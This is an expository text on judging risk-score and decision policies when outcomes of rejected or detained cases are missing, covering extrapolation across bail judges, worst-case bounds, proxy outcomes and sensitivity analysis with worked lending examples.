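In the invented case, 9.4% of the defendants the strict judge released failed to return (75 of 800), compared with 10.0% of those the lenient judge released (90 of 900). A straight line through these two points reaches 10.6% at a release rate of 100%. This implies that about 16 of the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained would have failed to return, whereas the bounds allowed any number from 0 to 100.

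The estimated base rate depends on the assumed shape of the line. Suppose a third judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 54 of them fail, a rate of 9.0%. The best-fitting straight line for the three points gives a base rate of 10.2%, while a curve that passes through all three gives 10.9%. The difference is small because the most lenient judge is close to releasing everyone. If that judge had released only half the defendants, the choice of curve could have changed the estimate greatly.

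Extrapolation can also estimate the outcomes that contraction leaves unknown. Of the 800 defendants the algorithm would release, the lenient judge released 760, of whom 55 failed (7.2%). Suppose the strict judge released 680 defendants with the same low scores, of whom 48 failed (7.1%). Extending the line through these two points to all 800 defendants gives about 59 failures, so the algorithm's failure rate when it decides alone would be about 5.9%. That is clearly below the strict judge's 7.5%, whereas the bounds of 5.5% and 9.5% were on either side of it. Judges tend to release most low-scoring defendants, so this group usually requires less extrapolation than defendants as a whole.

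### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this kind of extrapolation to study judges who already had an algorithm's advice. They built on Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), who had extrapolated across randomly assigned decision-makers in a similar way. The 2023 paper uses data from a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to adopt a risk score for bail. The score comes with a recommendation to release or detain, which judges often override.

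They first take all defendants with scores at or below a cutoff and estimate, by extrapolating across judges, how many would miss court or be arrested again if the court released them all. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges use. They then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate and work out, after allowing for chance, what share of judges do better or worse. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who overrides the algorithm only to be more lenient or strict is not making a prediction error.

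On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Since these results depend on an extrapolation, the researchers tried different curves. They also tried extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge and using bounds for the remaining defendants. The results were similar each time, so they are unlikely to come from one convenient choice of curve.

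Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges' hidden information improved their decisions. They built a second algorithm that predicted the decisions of each group of judges from the recorded features alone. A judge who does better than this imitation must have gained from unrecorded information. The best judges did better than their imitation and the others did worse. When the New York researchers ran a similar test, the imitation did much better than the judges as a whole. Much of the unrecorded influence on a typical judge's decisions is therefore probably noise, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. The information that the best judges use distorts an evaluation, although such noise does not.

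In surveys, the best judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

The simulated gains have not yet produced large improvements in court. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review mostly American research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and conclude that introducing risk scores has had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They cite high override rates as one reason for further study. They also find that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results, so New York's figures may not hold elsewhere.

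### Judges with different cases or different skills

Small differences between caseloads can account for an entire result. If the strict judge in the invented case often works on Saturday nights, when the police bring in riskier defendants, we would expect a higher failure rate. If the strict judge's cases were 25% riskier than the lenient judge's, the strict judge's 75 failures would correspond to 60 on an equal caseload, the same number that contraction gives the algorithm. An analyst can check whether the judges' defendants have similar ages, charges and criminal records, but not whether they are alike in ways that nobody recorded.

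Judges can also change how released defendants behave. One judge may order drug treatment or set high bail, while another releases the same person without conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues treat every case as a choice between release and detention. Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges in their study were much more likely to order treatment or counselling, so some of their success may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting who will fail.

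Differences in skill are harder to deal with, because contraction keeps the lenient judge's detentions, so the algorithm's results benefit from that judge's skill. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 defendants would fail to return. The lenient judge, who had 90 failures, must have detained the other 60, an impressive result for only 100 detentions. A less perceptive judge with the same release rate might have detained only 25 of the 150, leaving 125 failures among the 900 released. If the same algorithm again removed a third of the failures, 83 would remain, and it would now do worse than the strict judge, who had 75.

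Kleinberg and colleagues looked for such a difference in New York. They trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would fail to appear. The predictions closely matched the recorded outcomes. They would have been too low if the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risks. The researchers also compared each judge's more lenient and less lenient periods. When a judge released 10 percentage points more defendants than usual, the failure rate differed from what the recorded features predicted by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce.

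These checks make it less likely that the contraction results are due to the lenient judges' skill. But they cover only people whom some judge released, so they cannot show how defendants detained by every judge would have behaved if released.

Extrapolation can work even when judges differ in skill, as long as skill is unrelated to release rate, because the differences then scatter judges around the line without tilting it. If the more lenient judges were also the better ones, the line would be too flat and the estimated base rate too low. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the best judges were spread evenly across release rates, so this problem was probably small. It could be larger in other courts, where experienced judges might be both more lenient and more accurate.

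### When nobody is lenient enough

Contraction can only test policies at least as strict as the most lenient decision-maker. The most lenient fifth of New York judges released 82.9% of defendants. The study's estimate of 42% fewer detainees corresponds to a detention rate of 15.4%, which means releasing 84.6%. Contraction could not have produced this estimate, because the policy is more lenient than even the most lenient fifth of judges.

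The limit is much tighter in lending. Monedo accepted at most 40% of applicants, and 39% of its borrowers fell badly behind on their payments. Even at an acceptance rate of 40%, the known defaulters would make up about 16% of all applicants, and the other 60% would have no outcome. If everyone got a loan, the default rate could then be anywhere from 16% to 76%. The estimate from a group Monedo approved at random was 66%. An automated lender like Monedo also has no lenient and strict officers to compare, because one formula decides every case.

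In *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis considers it a major drawback that contraction needs judges at each release rate, and proposes a regression estimate that works for any rate. The model assumes that all judges assess risk in the same way from the same recorded features and differ only in how much risk they accept. This assumption removes the need for a lenient judge, but it also rules out hidden information, which was the original reason for comparing judges.

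## Bounds that assume little about the rejected

A lender that has no lenient officers to compare, and does not want to assume that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones, can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each error rate. The method goes back to Charles Manski's work in 1989. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes with the values that make the rate lowest, then with the values that make it highest. The two resulting rates are the worst-case bounds.

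### The least and most favourable outcomes

In the lending example, the officers rejected 600 low scorers and 3,000 high scorers, and the new rule would reject all high scorers. Its true positive rate is highest if all 3,000 rejected high scorers would have defaulted and all 600 rejected low scorers would have repaid. The rule would then catch 3,200 of 3,470 defaulters, or 92.2%. In the opposite case it would catch 200 of 1,070, or 18.7%.

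The same two cases give the bounds on the false positive rate. In the first, the rule rejects 800 of 6,530 good customers (12.3%), and in the second it rejects 3,800 of 8,930 (42.6%). The AUC could be anything from 0.38 to 0.90, so without further assumptions the lender cannot rule out that its score ranks applicants worse than random guessing.

The bounds do not need overlap. If the officers had rejected every high scorer, weighting would have failed. The true positive rate would still have had bounds, but useless ones of 0% and 93.7%. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how well a new way of matching reviewers to papers would work. It uses worst-case bounds because some of the new pairings could never have occurred under the old method.

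For a simple average of yes-or-no outcomes, the distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing. The lender has no outcome for 36% of its applicants, so the default rate if it approved everyone lies between 4.7% and 40.7%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the distance for ratings from 1 to M as M − 1 times the missing share, and shows that no narrower range is valid without extra information. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the method does not work when an outcome has no upper limit. For example, an employer would have to assume a maximum to bound the average sales that rejected job applicants would have made.

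### Why more data does not narrow the bounds

Collecting more applications would not narrow these ranges, because each new batch adds missing outcomes as well as recorded ones. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem and distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows.

A confidence interval can account for both the unknown outcomes and sampling error. The usual method, from Guido Imbens and Manski, extends the range a little beyond each bound to allow for sampling error. The new rule's failure rate is between 2.7% and 8.7%, because 270 of the low scorers are known to have defaulted and up to 600 more might have. With 10,000 applicants, the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.2%. With a million applicants and the same percentages, it would run from 2.7% to 8.7%. Adding more applicants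 would not narrow it below six percentage points, because 6% of the outcomes would still be unknown.

Many statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also criticizes such bounds in studies of treatments, because they often leave open whether a treatment helps or harms.

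Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data establish. Analysts who disagree about rejected applicants can all accept the range, but they will accept a single figure only if they share the assumption behind it. His Law of Decreasing Credibility states that the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes. He thinks the assumption that outcomes are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

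Cochran's objection matters more for some rates than for others. A range of 18.7% to 92.2% for the true positive rate is too wide to help anyone choose a rule. The range for the failure rate is much narrower because it depends on only 600 missing outcomes. If the new rule accepted nobody whom the officers had rejected, the upper and lower bounds on the failure rate would be equal. A lender planning a small change to its policy may therefore learn enough from the bounds without making any assumptions.

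### The risk difference, δ(x)

Between accepting the worst case and assuming selection on recorded features, an analyst can limit how much rejected and accepted cases differ. Rambachan and colleagues do this with a function, δ(x), the risk of rejected cases minus the risk of accepted cases with the same recorded features:

δ(x) = P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

The risk for all cases with those features is then

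P(Y\* = 1 | X = x) = μ₁(x) + (1 − π₁(x)) × δ(x)

where μ₁(x) is the risk among accepted cases and 1 − π₁(x) is the share rejected. In World B, 20% of accepted high scorers and 40% of rejected ones would default, so δ is 20 percentage points. The officers rejected 75% of high scorers, which makes the overall risk 20% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

The lender can estimate everything on the right-hand side except δ(x). Setting δ(x) to zero assumes selection on recorded features and gives the estimates for World A. Letting it take every possible value gives the worst-case bounds. For high scorers, δ can be as low as −20 points, if no rejected high scorer would have defaulted, or as high as 80 points, if all of them would have, so their overall risk lies between 5% and 80%. For low scorers, the range is only 4.5% to 14.5%, because the officers rejected just a tenth of them.

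Any assumption about hidden information that limits δ(x) gives a range between these extremes. Rambachan and colleagues show that such limits follow from differences between randomly assigned judges, or from a cap on how many times riskier rejected cases may be than accepted ones.

### Simple averages and joint bounds

Once the analyst has chosen limits for δ(x), the failure rate is easy to bound. It is the sum of the risks of everyone the new rule would accept, divided by the number of applicants, which the lender knows. The analyst uses the lowest allowed δ(x) in every risk to get the lower bound and the highest to get the upper bound. The same method bounds the default rate among the loans the rule would make, because the lender can count those loans.

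The mean squared error of a risk score is also an average, but the analyst has to choose δ case by case. An extra default increases the error for someone with a predicted risk below 50% and reduces it for someone above. The upper bound therefore uses the highest δ for people below 50% and the lowest for people above.

The true positive rate is harder, because its denominator is the unknown number of defaulters. Let h be the number of rejected high scorers who would have defaulted, and l the number of rejected low scorers. Then

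true positive rate = (200 + h) ÷ (470 + h + l)

Since h appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the analyst has to use the same value of h in each. Bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 200/4,070, or 4.9%, and an upper bound of 3,200/470, or 681%. The lower bound would require every rejected high scorer to be a repayer in the numerator and a defaulter in the denominator.

The true positive rate reaches its extremes when the missing outcomes are all bad on one side of the cutoff and all good on the other. Calculating the rate once with every missing outcome good and once with every one bad gives too narrow a range, although that method works for an average. Here it gives 42.6% and 78.6%, which leaves out World B, where the true positive rate is 80.9%.

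In general, the true positive rate is one weighted sum of the δ(x) values divided by another, so finding its largest or smallest value is a linear-fractional program. A standard method, due to Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, treats one divided by the denominator as an extra unknown, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that common software can solve. If the limits on δ(x) apply to each kind of case separately, no solver is needed. The upper bound uses the highest δ(x) for everyone the rule would reject and the lowest for everyone it would accept, and the lower bound does the reverse.

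The true and false positive rates also depend on the same missing outcomes, so an evaluation should not treat their ranges as independent. In the example, a true positive rate of 92.2% can occur only with a false positive rate of 12.3%, but a reader who saw only the two ranges might think it could occur with a false positive rate of 42.6%.

### Assuming that rejected applicants are no safer

Officers who try to avoid defaults should on average reject riskier people than they accept. An analyst may therefore assume that δ(x) is never negative, meaning that rejected applicants are at least as likely to default as accepted ones with the same score. Under this assumption, at least 600 of the rejected high scorers and at least 30 of the rejected low scorers would have defaulted, which are the numbers in World A.

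This assumption raises the lower bound on the true positive rate from 18.7% to 47.9%, so the original estimate of 42.6% from accepted cases was too low. It also implies that at least 11.0% of applicants would default if the lender approved everyone, so a lender that breaks even at a 10% default rate would lose money. The upper bounds hardly change, because the assumption does not limit how risky rejected applicants can be.

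Rambachan and colleagues make this assumption in their study of an Australian bank. It is open to the same doubt as a parcelling factor above one, because some applicants may have declined the bank's loan for a better offer elsewhere. The assumption is easier to defend for applicants the bank rejected, so a lender that records who was rejected and who declined should treat the two groups separately.

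A second possible assumption is that rejected high scorers are at least as risky as rejected low scorers. This raises the lower bound to 67.2%. The lowest rate now occurs when 20% of both groups would have defaulted. The shortcut misses this case because the assumption makes one group's possible default rates depend on the other's. But officers accepted nine in ten low scorers, and may have had unusually strong reasons for rejecting the rest. If they had evidence of fraud, for example, rejected low scorers could be the riskier group.

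### Proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is a related event that the analyst can observe for both accepted and rejected cases. Rambachan and colleagues cite Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who used default on other credit, such as a credit card, as a proxy for default on a mortgage. They also cite Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who used untested patients' later health to judge whether they had been ill.

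The method assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among rejected and accepted cases with the same recorded features. Suppose the lender can see whether each applicant defaulted on a credit card. Among accepted high scorers, the card and the loan had the same result for 90% of people. Among rejected high scorers, 30% defaulted on the card. If the two results would also match for 90% of this group, the group's loan default rate would be between 20% and 40%. It would be 20% if the remaining 10% all defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, and 40% if they all kept up with their card payments but would have defaulted on the loan.

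With γ for the share of matches and p for the share of rejected cases with a bad proxy outcome, the general bounds on the risk of rejected cases are

|1 − γ − p| and 1 − |γ − p|

The distance between the bounds is twice the smallest of γ, 1 − γ, p and 1 − p. A proxy gives a narrow range if it nearly always matches or if its bad outcomes are very rare. In the second case, the narrow range depends heavily on the assumption of equal matching, because the proxy identifies few of the bad outcomes.

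If the match is 95% for low scorers and 10% of rejected low scorers defaulted on the card, their loan default rate would be between 5% and 15%. The table compares the resulting error rates with those from the other assumptions. It also includes error rates for a lender that knows from outside data that 17.3% of all applicants would default, as in World B.

| Assumption | True positive rate | False positive rate | Failure rate | Default rate if the lender approved everyone |
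|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7–92.2% | 12.3–42.6% | 2.7–8.7% | 4.7–40.7% |
| Rejected applicants no safer than accepted ones with the same score | 47.9–91.4% | 12.3–38.4% | 3.0–8.7% | 11.0–40.7% |
| The same, and rejected high scorers no safer than rejected low scorers | 67.2–91.4% | 12.3–36.3% | 3.0–8.7% | 11.0–40.7% |
| Rejected applicants no safer, and overall default rate known | 49.7–82.7% | 31.1–38.0% | 3.0–8.7% | 17.3% |
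| Credit card proxy | 69.0–82.4% | 31.3–36.2% | 3.0–3.6% | 11.0–17.6% |

The proxy gives by far the narrowest ranges for the failure rate, because nothing else indicates how risky the rejected low scorers could be.

These gains disappear if the match is worse among rejected applicants. If the match were 70% instead of 90% for rejected high scorers, their default rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The lender cannot check this because it has no loan outcomes for them, and it has good reason to expect a difference. Being refused a loan may lead someone to run up card debt instead and default on it. People without a card cannot default on one, so a file that counts them as good customers will understate the risk.

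In medicine, the test itself can weaken the match. A doctor who finds a heart problem will treat it, so the patient may stay healthy, whereas an untested patient with the same problem may not. Later health would then match the diagnosis less often among tested patients than among untested ones. A proxy can also be more accurate for one group than for another. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an American health-care algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. It used medical spending as a proxy for illness, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

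### Improving a rule whatever the missing outcomes

Bounds are even wider when an auditor compares groups, because each group's missing outcomes can vary separately. If two groups each had the same records as the lender's 10,000 applicants, either group's true positive rate could be up to 73.5 points higher than the other's. With the card data, the difference could still be as large as 13.4 points.

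Statistical parity, a measure of fairness, avoids the problem because it compares the share of each group that a rule rejects, which a lender can count without knowing any outcomes. Liu and colleagues, economists who study trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, use it to determine whether an alternative to an employer's selection practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Under American employment law, the existence of such an alternative can make the original practice unlawful, so a court or regulator may need to know whether there is one.

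Their result applies to yes-or-no outcomes and to one measure of accuracy, classification error. This is the share of people whom the rule either accepts though they would default or rejects though they would repay. They assume nothing about how past decision-makers chose.

The test fills in every missing outcome so that the current rule is right, counting people the rule would reject as defaulters and people it would accept as repayers. Where an alternative rule makes the same decision as the current one, the missing outcome does not affect the comparison. Where the decisions differ, the filled-in outcome is the least favorable one for the alternative. If the alternative still makes fewer errors than the current rule in both groups, without widening the gap between the groups' rejection rates, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes are.

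Liu and colleagues prove that whenever this test shows the current rule can be improved, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy. This alternative uses applicants' recorded features but not their group.

Suppose a current rule would reject a type of applicant that is equally common in both groups. Of every 1,000 such applicants in each group, officers had accepted 700, of whom 600 repaid and 100 defaulted. Rejecting all 1,000 would cause at least 600 errors, and accepting them would cause at most 400, even if all 300 applicants with unknown outcomes would have defaulted. Accepting them reduces errors by between 200 and 800 per 1,000 applicants and leaves the gap in rejection rates between the groups unchanged.

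Such a guarantee is possible only if each group includes some kind of applicant for which the current rule is known to be wrong about more than half of the people. In the main example, only 800 of the 4,000 high scorers are known good customers, well short of half. A lender that has accepted fewer than half of every kind of applicant cannot obtain the guarantee. Failing to find an improvement is weak evidence for the current rule, since it means only that some set of missing outcomes would justify keeping that rule.

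The theorem requires both good and bad recorded outcomes for every type of case, so it does not cover types of applicants whom the officers never accepted. In their October 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues were still developing a way to allow for sampling error in this test and exploring other measures of accuracy.

Other measures would matter to lenders, because classification error treats a default and a lost good customer as equally costly. A lender that breaks even at a default rate of 10% loses as much on one default as it earns on nine good loans. In the example with 1,000 applicants, between 10% and 40% of the newly accepted people would default, so the lender would at best break even on the extra loans, even though the alternative rule is certain to make fewer errors.

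## Testing how much hidden information a conclusion survives

In the lending example, the new rule catches 72.7% of defaulters if rejected applicants resemble accepted ones with the same score. If the two groups can differ in any way, it catches between 18.7% and 92.2%. Few lenders would believe the first assumption, and the range under the second is too wide to be of much use to them. Sensitivity analysis tests assumptions between these two extremes. The analyst limits how far the groups may differ, recalculates the error rates, and repeats this with looser and looser limits.

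The limit is a number, Γ (gamma), called the sensitivity parameter. In its simplest version, the default rate of rejected applicants must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the default rate of accepted applicants with the same score. At Γ = 1 the two rates are equal, which is selection on recorded features. As Γ grows, the ranges approach the worst-case bounds. In terms of the risk difference δ(x), the limits are

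(1/Γ − 1) × μ₁(x) ≤ δ(x) ≤ (Γ − 1) × μ₁(x)

Parcelling also multiplies the accepted default rate by a factor, but the analyst has to pick a single factor. Here the analyst allows every factor from 1/Γ to Γ, and the factor can differ from one score to another.

With Γ = 2, between 10% and 40% of the 3,000 rejected high scorers would have defaulted, or 300 to 1,200 people. For the 600 rejected low scorers, the range is 2.5% to 10%, or 15 to 60 people. The true positive rate is lowest with the fewest defaults among rejected high scorers and the most among rejected low scorers: (200 + 300) ÷ (470 + 300 + 60) = 60.2%. It is highest in the opposite case: (200 + 1,200) ÷ (470 + 1,200 + 15) = 83.1%.

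| Γ | True positive rate | False positive rate | Failure rate | Default rate if the lender approved everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (World A) | 72.7% | 36.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 60.2–83.1% | 31.3–38.2% | 2.9–3.3% | 7.9–17.3% |
| 3 | 52.6–87.7% | 25.9–39.0% | 2.8–3.6% | 6.8–23.6% |
| 5 | 43.2–92.1% | 12.3–39.7% | 2.8–4.2% | 6.0–36.2% |
| No limit | 18.7–92.2% | 12.3–42.6% | 2.7–8.7% | 4.7–40.7% |

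An analyst can combine Γ with other assumptions. If rejected applicants are also no safer than accepted ones with the same score, their default rate is between 1 and Γ times the accepted applicants' rate. At Γ = 2, the true positive rate is then between 70.8% and 82.4%.

### Breakdown values

A lender usually wants to know whether a particular claim holds rather than how wide a range is. The claim's breakdown value is the smallest Γ at which it could be false.

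Take the claim that the new rule catches at least half of all defaulters. At a given Γ, the lowest possible true positive rate is

(200 + 600/Γ) ÷ (470 + 600/Γ + 30Γ)

because at least 600/Γ rejected high scorers and at most 30Γ rejected low scorers would have defaulted. Setting this equal to one half gives 3Γ² + 7Γ − 60 = 0, and the positive solution is about 3.46. The claim therefore holds as long as the default rates of rejected and accepted applicants with the same score differ by a factor of less than 3.46.

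Other claims from the same file are much less robust to hidden information, such as the claim that a lender with a break-even default rate of 10% would lose money by approving everyone. The lowest possible number of defaults is 470 + 630/Γ, which falls to the break-even level of 1,000 at Γ = 1.19. Approving everyone would therefore break even if rejected applicants were only 16% less likely to default than accepted ones with the same scores. The claim holds at every Γ only if rejected applicants are no safer than accepted ones.

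A breakdown value describes the least favourable combination of outcomes. At Γ = 3.46, the new rule catches only half of defaulters if 5.8% of the rejected high scorers and 17.3% of the rejected low scorers would have defaulted. The low scorers, whose scores are better, would have to be three times as risky as the high scorers. If the lender assumes that rejected high scorers are at least as risky as rejected low scorers, the breakdown value rises to 6.9. If it assumes instead that rejected people are no safer than accepted people with the same score, the value is 17.7.

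The default rates of 5% and 20%, however, come from 270 and 200 defaults, so they could be somewhat off because of sampling error. If the lender allows for this by requiring the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay above one half, the breakdown value falls from 3.46 to about 2.7. With a much larger file, it would return to 3.46 but go no higher.

### Four versions of Γ

Researchers use the same letter for several limits, and a value of 2 is stricter in some than in others. The version used so far limits the risk ratio, the default rate of rejected applicants divided by that of accepted ones.

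A second version limits the odds ratio, requiring the odds of default among rejected cases to lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among accepted cases with the same features. If half of the accepted cases default, their odds are 1, so Γ = 2 allows odds from 0.5 to 2, or a risk from 33% to 67%. The risk-ratio version would allow a risk from 25% to 100%. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the odds-ratio limit to bound a model's largest prediction errors.

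The odds ratio has two technical advantages over the risk ratio. It never produces a risk above 100%, whereas a risk ratio has to be capped. It also gives the same answer whether the analyst counts defaults or repayments, a choice that matters a great deal with risk ratios. If 5% of accepted applicants default, a factor of 2 on the default rate allows default rates from 2.5% to 10%. A factor of 2 on the 95% repayment rate allows repayment rates from 47.5% to 100%, and so default rates from 0% to 52.5%. Neither an odds ratio nor a risk ratio on defaults works well for a kind of applicant with no recorded defaults, because any multiple of zero is zero, so the analyst would be assuming that no rejected applicant of that kind would have defaulted either.

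The other two versions limit how strongly hidden information affected past decisions. Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model (2006) compares the odds of acceptance given both the recorded features and the hidden information with the odds given the recorded features alone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, write the condition as

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) ÷ (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) ÷ (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

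where u is the hidden information, e is the probability of the past decision and Λ plays the part of Γ. Paul Rosenbaum's model, which is older, compares two people with the same recorded features and limits the ratio of their odds of acceptance.

World B shows how the four versions differ. The odds of acceptance were 200/1,200, or 0.17, for high scorers who would default, 800/1,800, or 0.44, for those who would repay, and 0.33 for all high scorers. Tan's model compares 0.17 and 0.44 with 0.33, and the larger discrepancy is a factor of 2. Rosenbaum's compares 0.44 with 0.17, a factor of 2.67. The odds of default among rejected and accepted high scorers also differ by a factor of 2.67, because swapping the roles of the two events doesn't change an odds ratio.

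| Version | What it compares | Risk allowed for rejected cases at Γ = 2 if the accepted risk is 50% | Γ needed to allow World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Default rates of rejected and accepted cases | 25–100% | 2.00 |
| Outcome odds ratio | Default odds of rejected and accepted cases | 33–67% | 2.67 |
| Tan | Acceptance odds with and without the hidden information | 25–75% | 2.00 |
| Rosenbaum | Acceptance odds of two people with the same recorded features | 33–67% | 2.67 |

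The last two rows are calculated as if the officers had known who would default. A hidden feature that predicted default imperfectly would have to influence their decisions more to produce the same difference in default rates.

At Γ = 2, the odds-ratio version gives a true positive rate between 62.0% and 80.8% in the lending example, which just excludes World B's 80.9%. On the same file, the claim that the rule catches at least half of defaulters has a breakdown value of 3.46 as a risk ratio and 4.03 as an odds ratio, so a published breakdown value means little unless its author names the version.

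Rambachan and colleagues prove that Tan's and Rosenbaum's models both imply the risk-ratio limits with the same number. They also cover a fifth version, which limits the change in the probability of acceptance rather than in the odds. In World B, officers accepted 25% of high scorers overall and 14% of those who would default, a difference of about 11 percentage points. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) covers a broader class of models that includes both Tan's and Rosenbaum's.

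Rambachan and colleagues prefer to place limits on outcomes because it is hard to say how an unrecorded factor affected the choices of judges, doctors or loan officers. This is even harder in lending, where a loan depends on the bank's offer and then on the applicant's response. But a credit manager may have some sense of how much worse rejected applicants would have done. That is a good argument for using the risk ratio in lending, though a lender that knows exactly how much discretion its officers had may find Tan's version easier to think about.

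### A credit score at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the risk-ratio version to 372,346 personal loan applications submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was for 10,000 Australian dollars. The bank funded about a third of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a risk score on funded applications from one part of the data and evaluated it on the rest. They assumed unfunded applicants were no safer than funded ones, so Γ limits only how much riskier the unfunded applicants could be.

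At Γ = 1, the score's AUC was 0.637. With two thirds of the outcomes missing, even a modest amount of hidden information (Γ = 1.5) meant that the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The lower figure is still better than random guessing, but the range runs from nearly useless to respectable.

They then asked whether the score was less accurate for people with lower incomes. At Γ = 1, its error was 24% larger for applications with incomes below the median than for those above it. This gap had a breakdown value of 1.69, so it could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features.

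The breakdown value of 1.69 comes from setting the error for higher-income applicants at its upper bound and the error for lower-income applicants at its lower bound. Hidden information of that strength could eliminate the gap only if it worked differently in the two groups, so the gap is more robust than one would conclude from the breakdown value alone.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. The study calls its measure the mean square error and gives an overall value of 0.143, but this is the size of a root mean square error. If 2% of loans default, predicting 2% for everyone gives a mean square error of about 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14. This doesn't affect the breakdown value, because the larger of two errors also has the larger square root. But with a default rate this low and a weak score, the error depends mostly on how many people default. A higher default rate among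 lower-income borrowers would produce much of the gap even if the score ranked borrowers equally well in both groups. The score came close to doing so, with an AUC of 0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it, and at Γ = 1.25 the two ranges overlapped almost completely.

The choice of Γ also matters when a bank builds a score. Rambachan and colleagues trained a cautious score that predicts the upper bound on each applicant's risk at Γ = 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

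### Estimating the bounds

With only two scores, an analyst can calculate the bounds by counting. With dozens of features, the analyst needs the doubly robust estimator's models of π₁(x) and μ₁(x). Under the risk-ratio version, the highest possible risk for applicants with features x is

μ₁(x) × [1 + (Γ − 1) × (1 − π₁(x))]

For high scorers at Γ = 2, this is 35%, the same as in World B. Replacing Γ with 1/Γ gives the lowest possible risk, 12.5%.

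For a failure rate or any other simple average, the analyst corrects each of these risks for errors in the two models, as the doubly robust estimator does, and then averages them over the relevant applicants. The usual formulas give confidence intervals for both bounds. For the true positive rate, Rambachan and colleagues split the data into three parts. They fit the two models on the first part and use the second to estimate the limits on each applicant's risk. On the third, they search for the combinations of risks within those limits that give the highest and lowest true positive rates. In simulations with 500 to 2,500 cases, the estimated bounds were off by less than half a percentage point on average.

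The odds-ratio version depends more on the accuracy of the default model. The risk-ratio limits are multiples of μ₁(x), so errors in the two models still multiply and stay small. But the odds-ratio limits are nonlinear functions of μ₁(x), and Mansouri's error bound includes the square of the default model's error whenever Γ is above 1. That term remains even if the analyst knows every acceptance probability exactly, so the quality of the default model is the main concern for a lender using this version.

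### Comparing two policies

A lender choosing between a new rule and its present practice needs to know only the difference in their performance. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can be much less uncertain than either policy's own error rate, because the missing outcomes of people whom both policies treat alike cancel out in many comparisons. The same happens in the test that Liu and colleagues use to look for a better rule.

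In the lending example, suppose the lender counts accepted defaulters and rejected good customers as errors. With no limit on hidden information, the new rule makes errors on 10.7% to 46.7% of applicants, and the officers made errors on 4.7% to 40.7%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the new rule's error rate could be from 30 percentage points lower than the officers' to 42 points higher.

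The rule and the officers disagree about only 1,600 people. Of the 1,000 high scorers whom the officers accepted and the rule would reject, 200 defaulted and 800 repaid, so the officers made 200 errors and the rule would make 800. The rule would also accept 600 low scorers whom the officers rejected. If *l* of those 600 would default, the rule makes *l* errors and the officers made 600 − *l*. The difference is (800 + *l*) − (200 + 600 − *l*), or 2*l*. The rule therefore makes between 0 and 1,200 more errors than the officers, which is 0 to 12 percentage points. The 3,000 high scorers whom both reject don't affect this difference, which removes most of the uncertainty. Without any assumption about rejected applicants, the lender knows that the new rule does not make fewer errors than the officers.

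The new rule may still be more profitable, because a default costs this lender as much as it earns on nine good loans. In units of the profit on one good loan, the officers earned 5,930 − 9 × 470, or 1,700. The new rule would earn 3,300 − 10*l*, where *l* is the number of the 600 rejected low scorers who would default. It would earn more than the officers did if *l* were below 160, or 26.7% of the 600. Accepted low scorers defaulted at 5%, so the breakdown value is 26.7/5, or 5.3. This is a firmer basis for a decision than any of the error rates alone, and it requires no assumption about the rejected high scorers.

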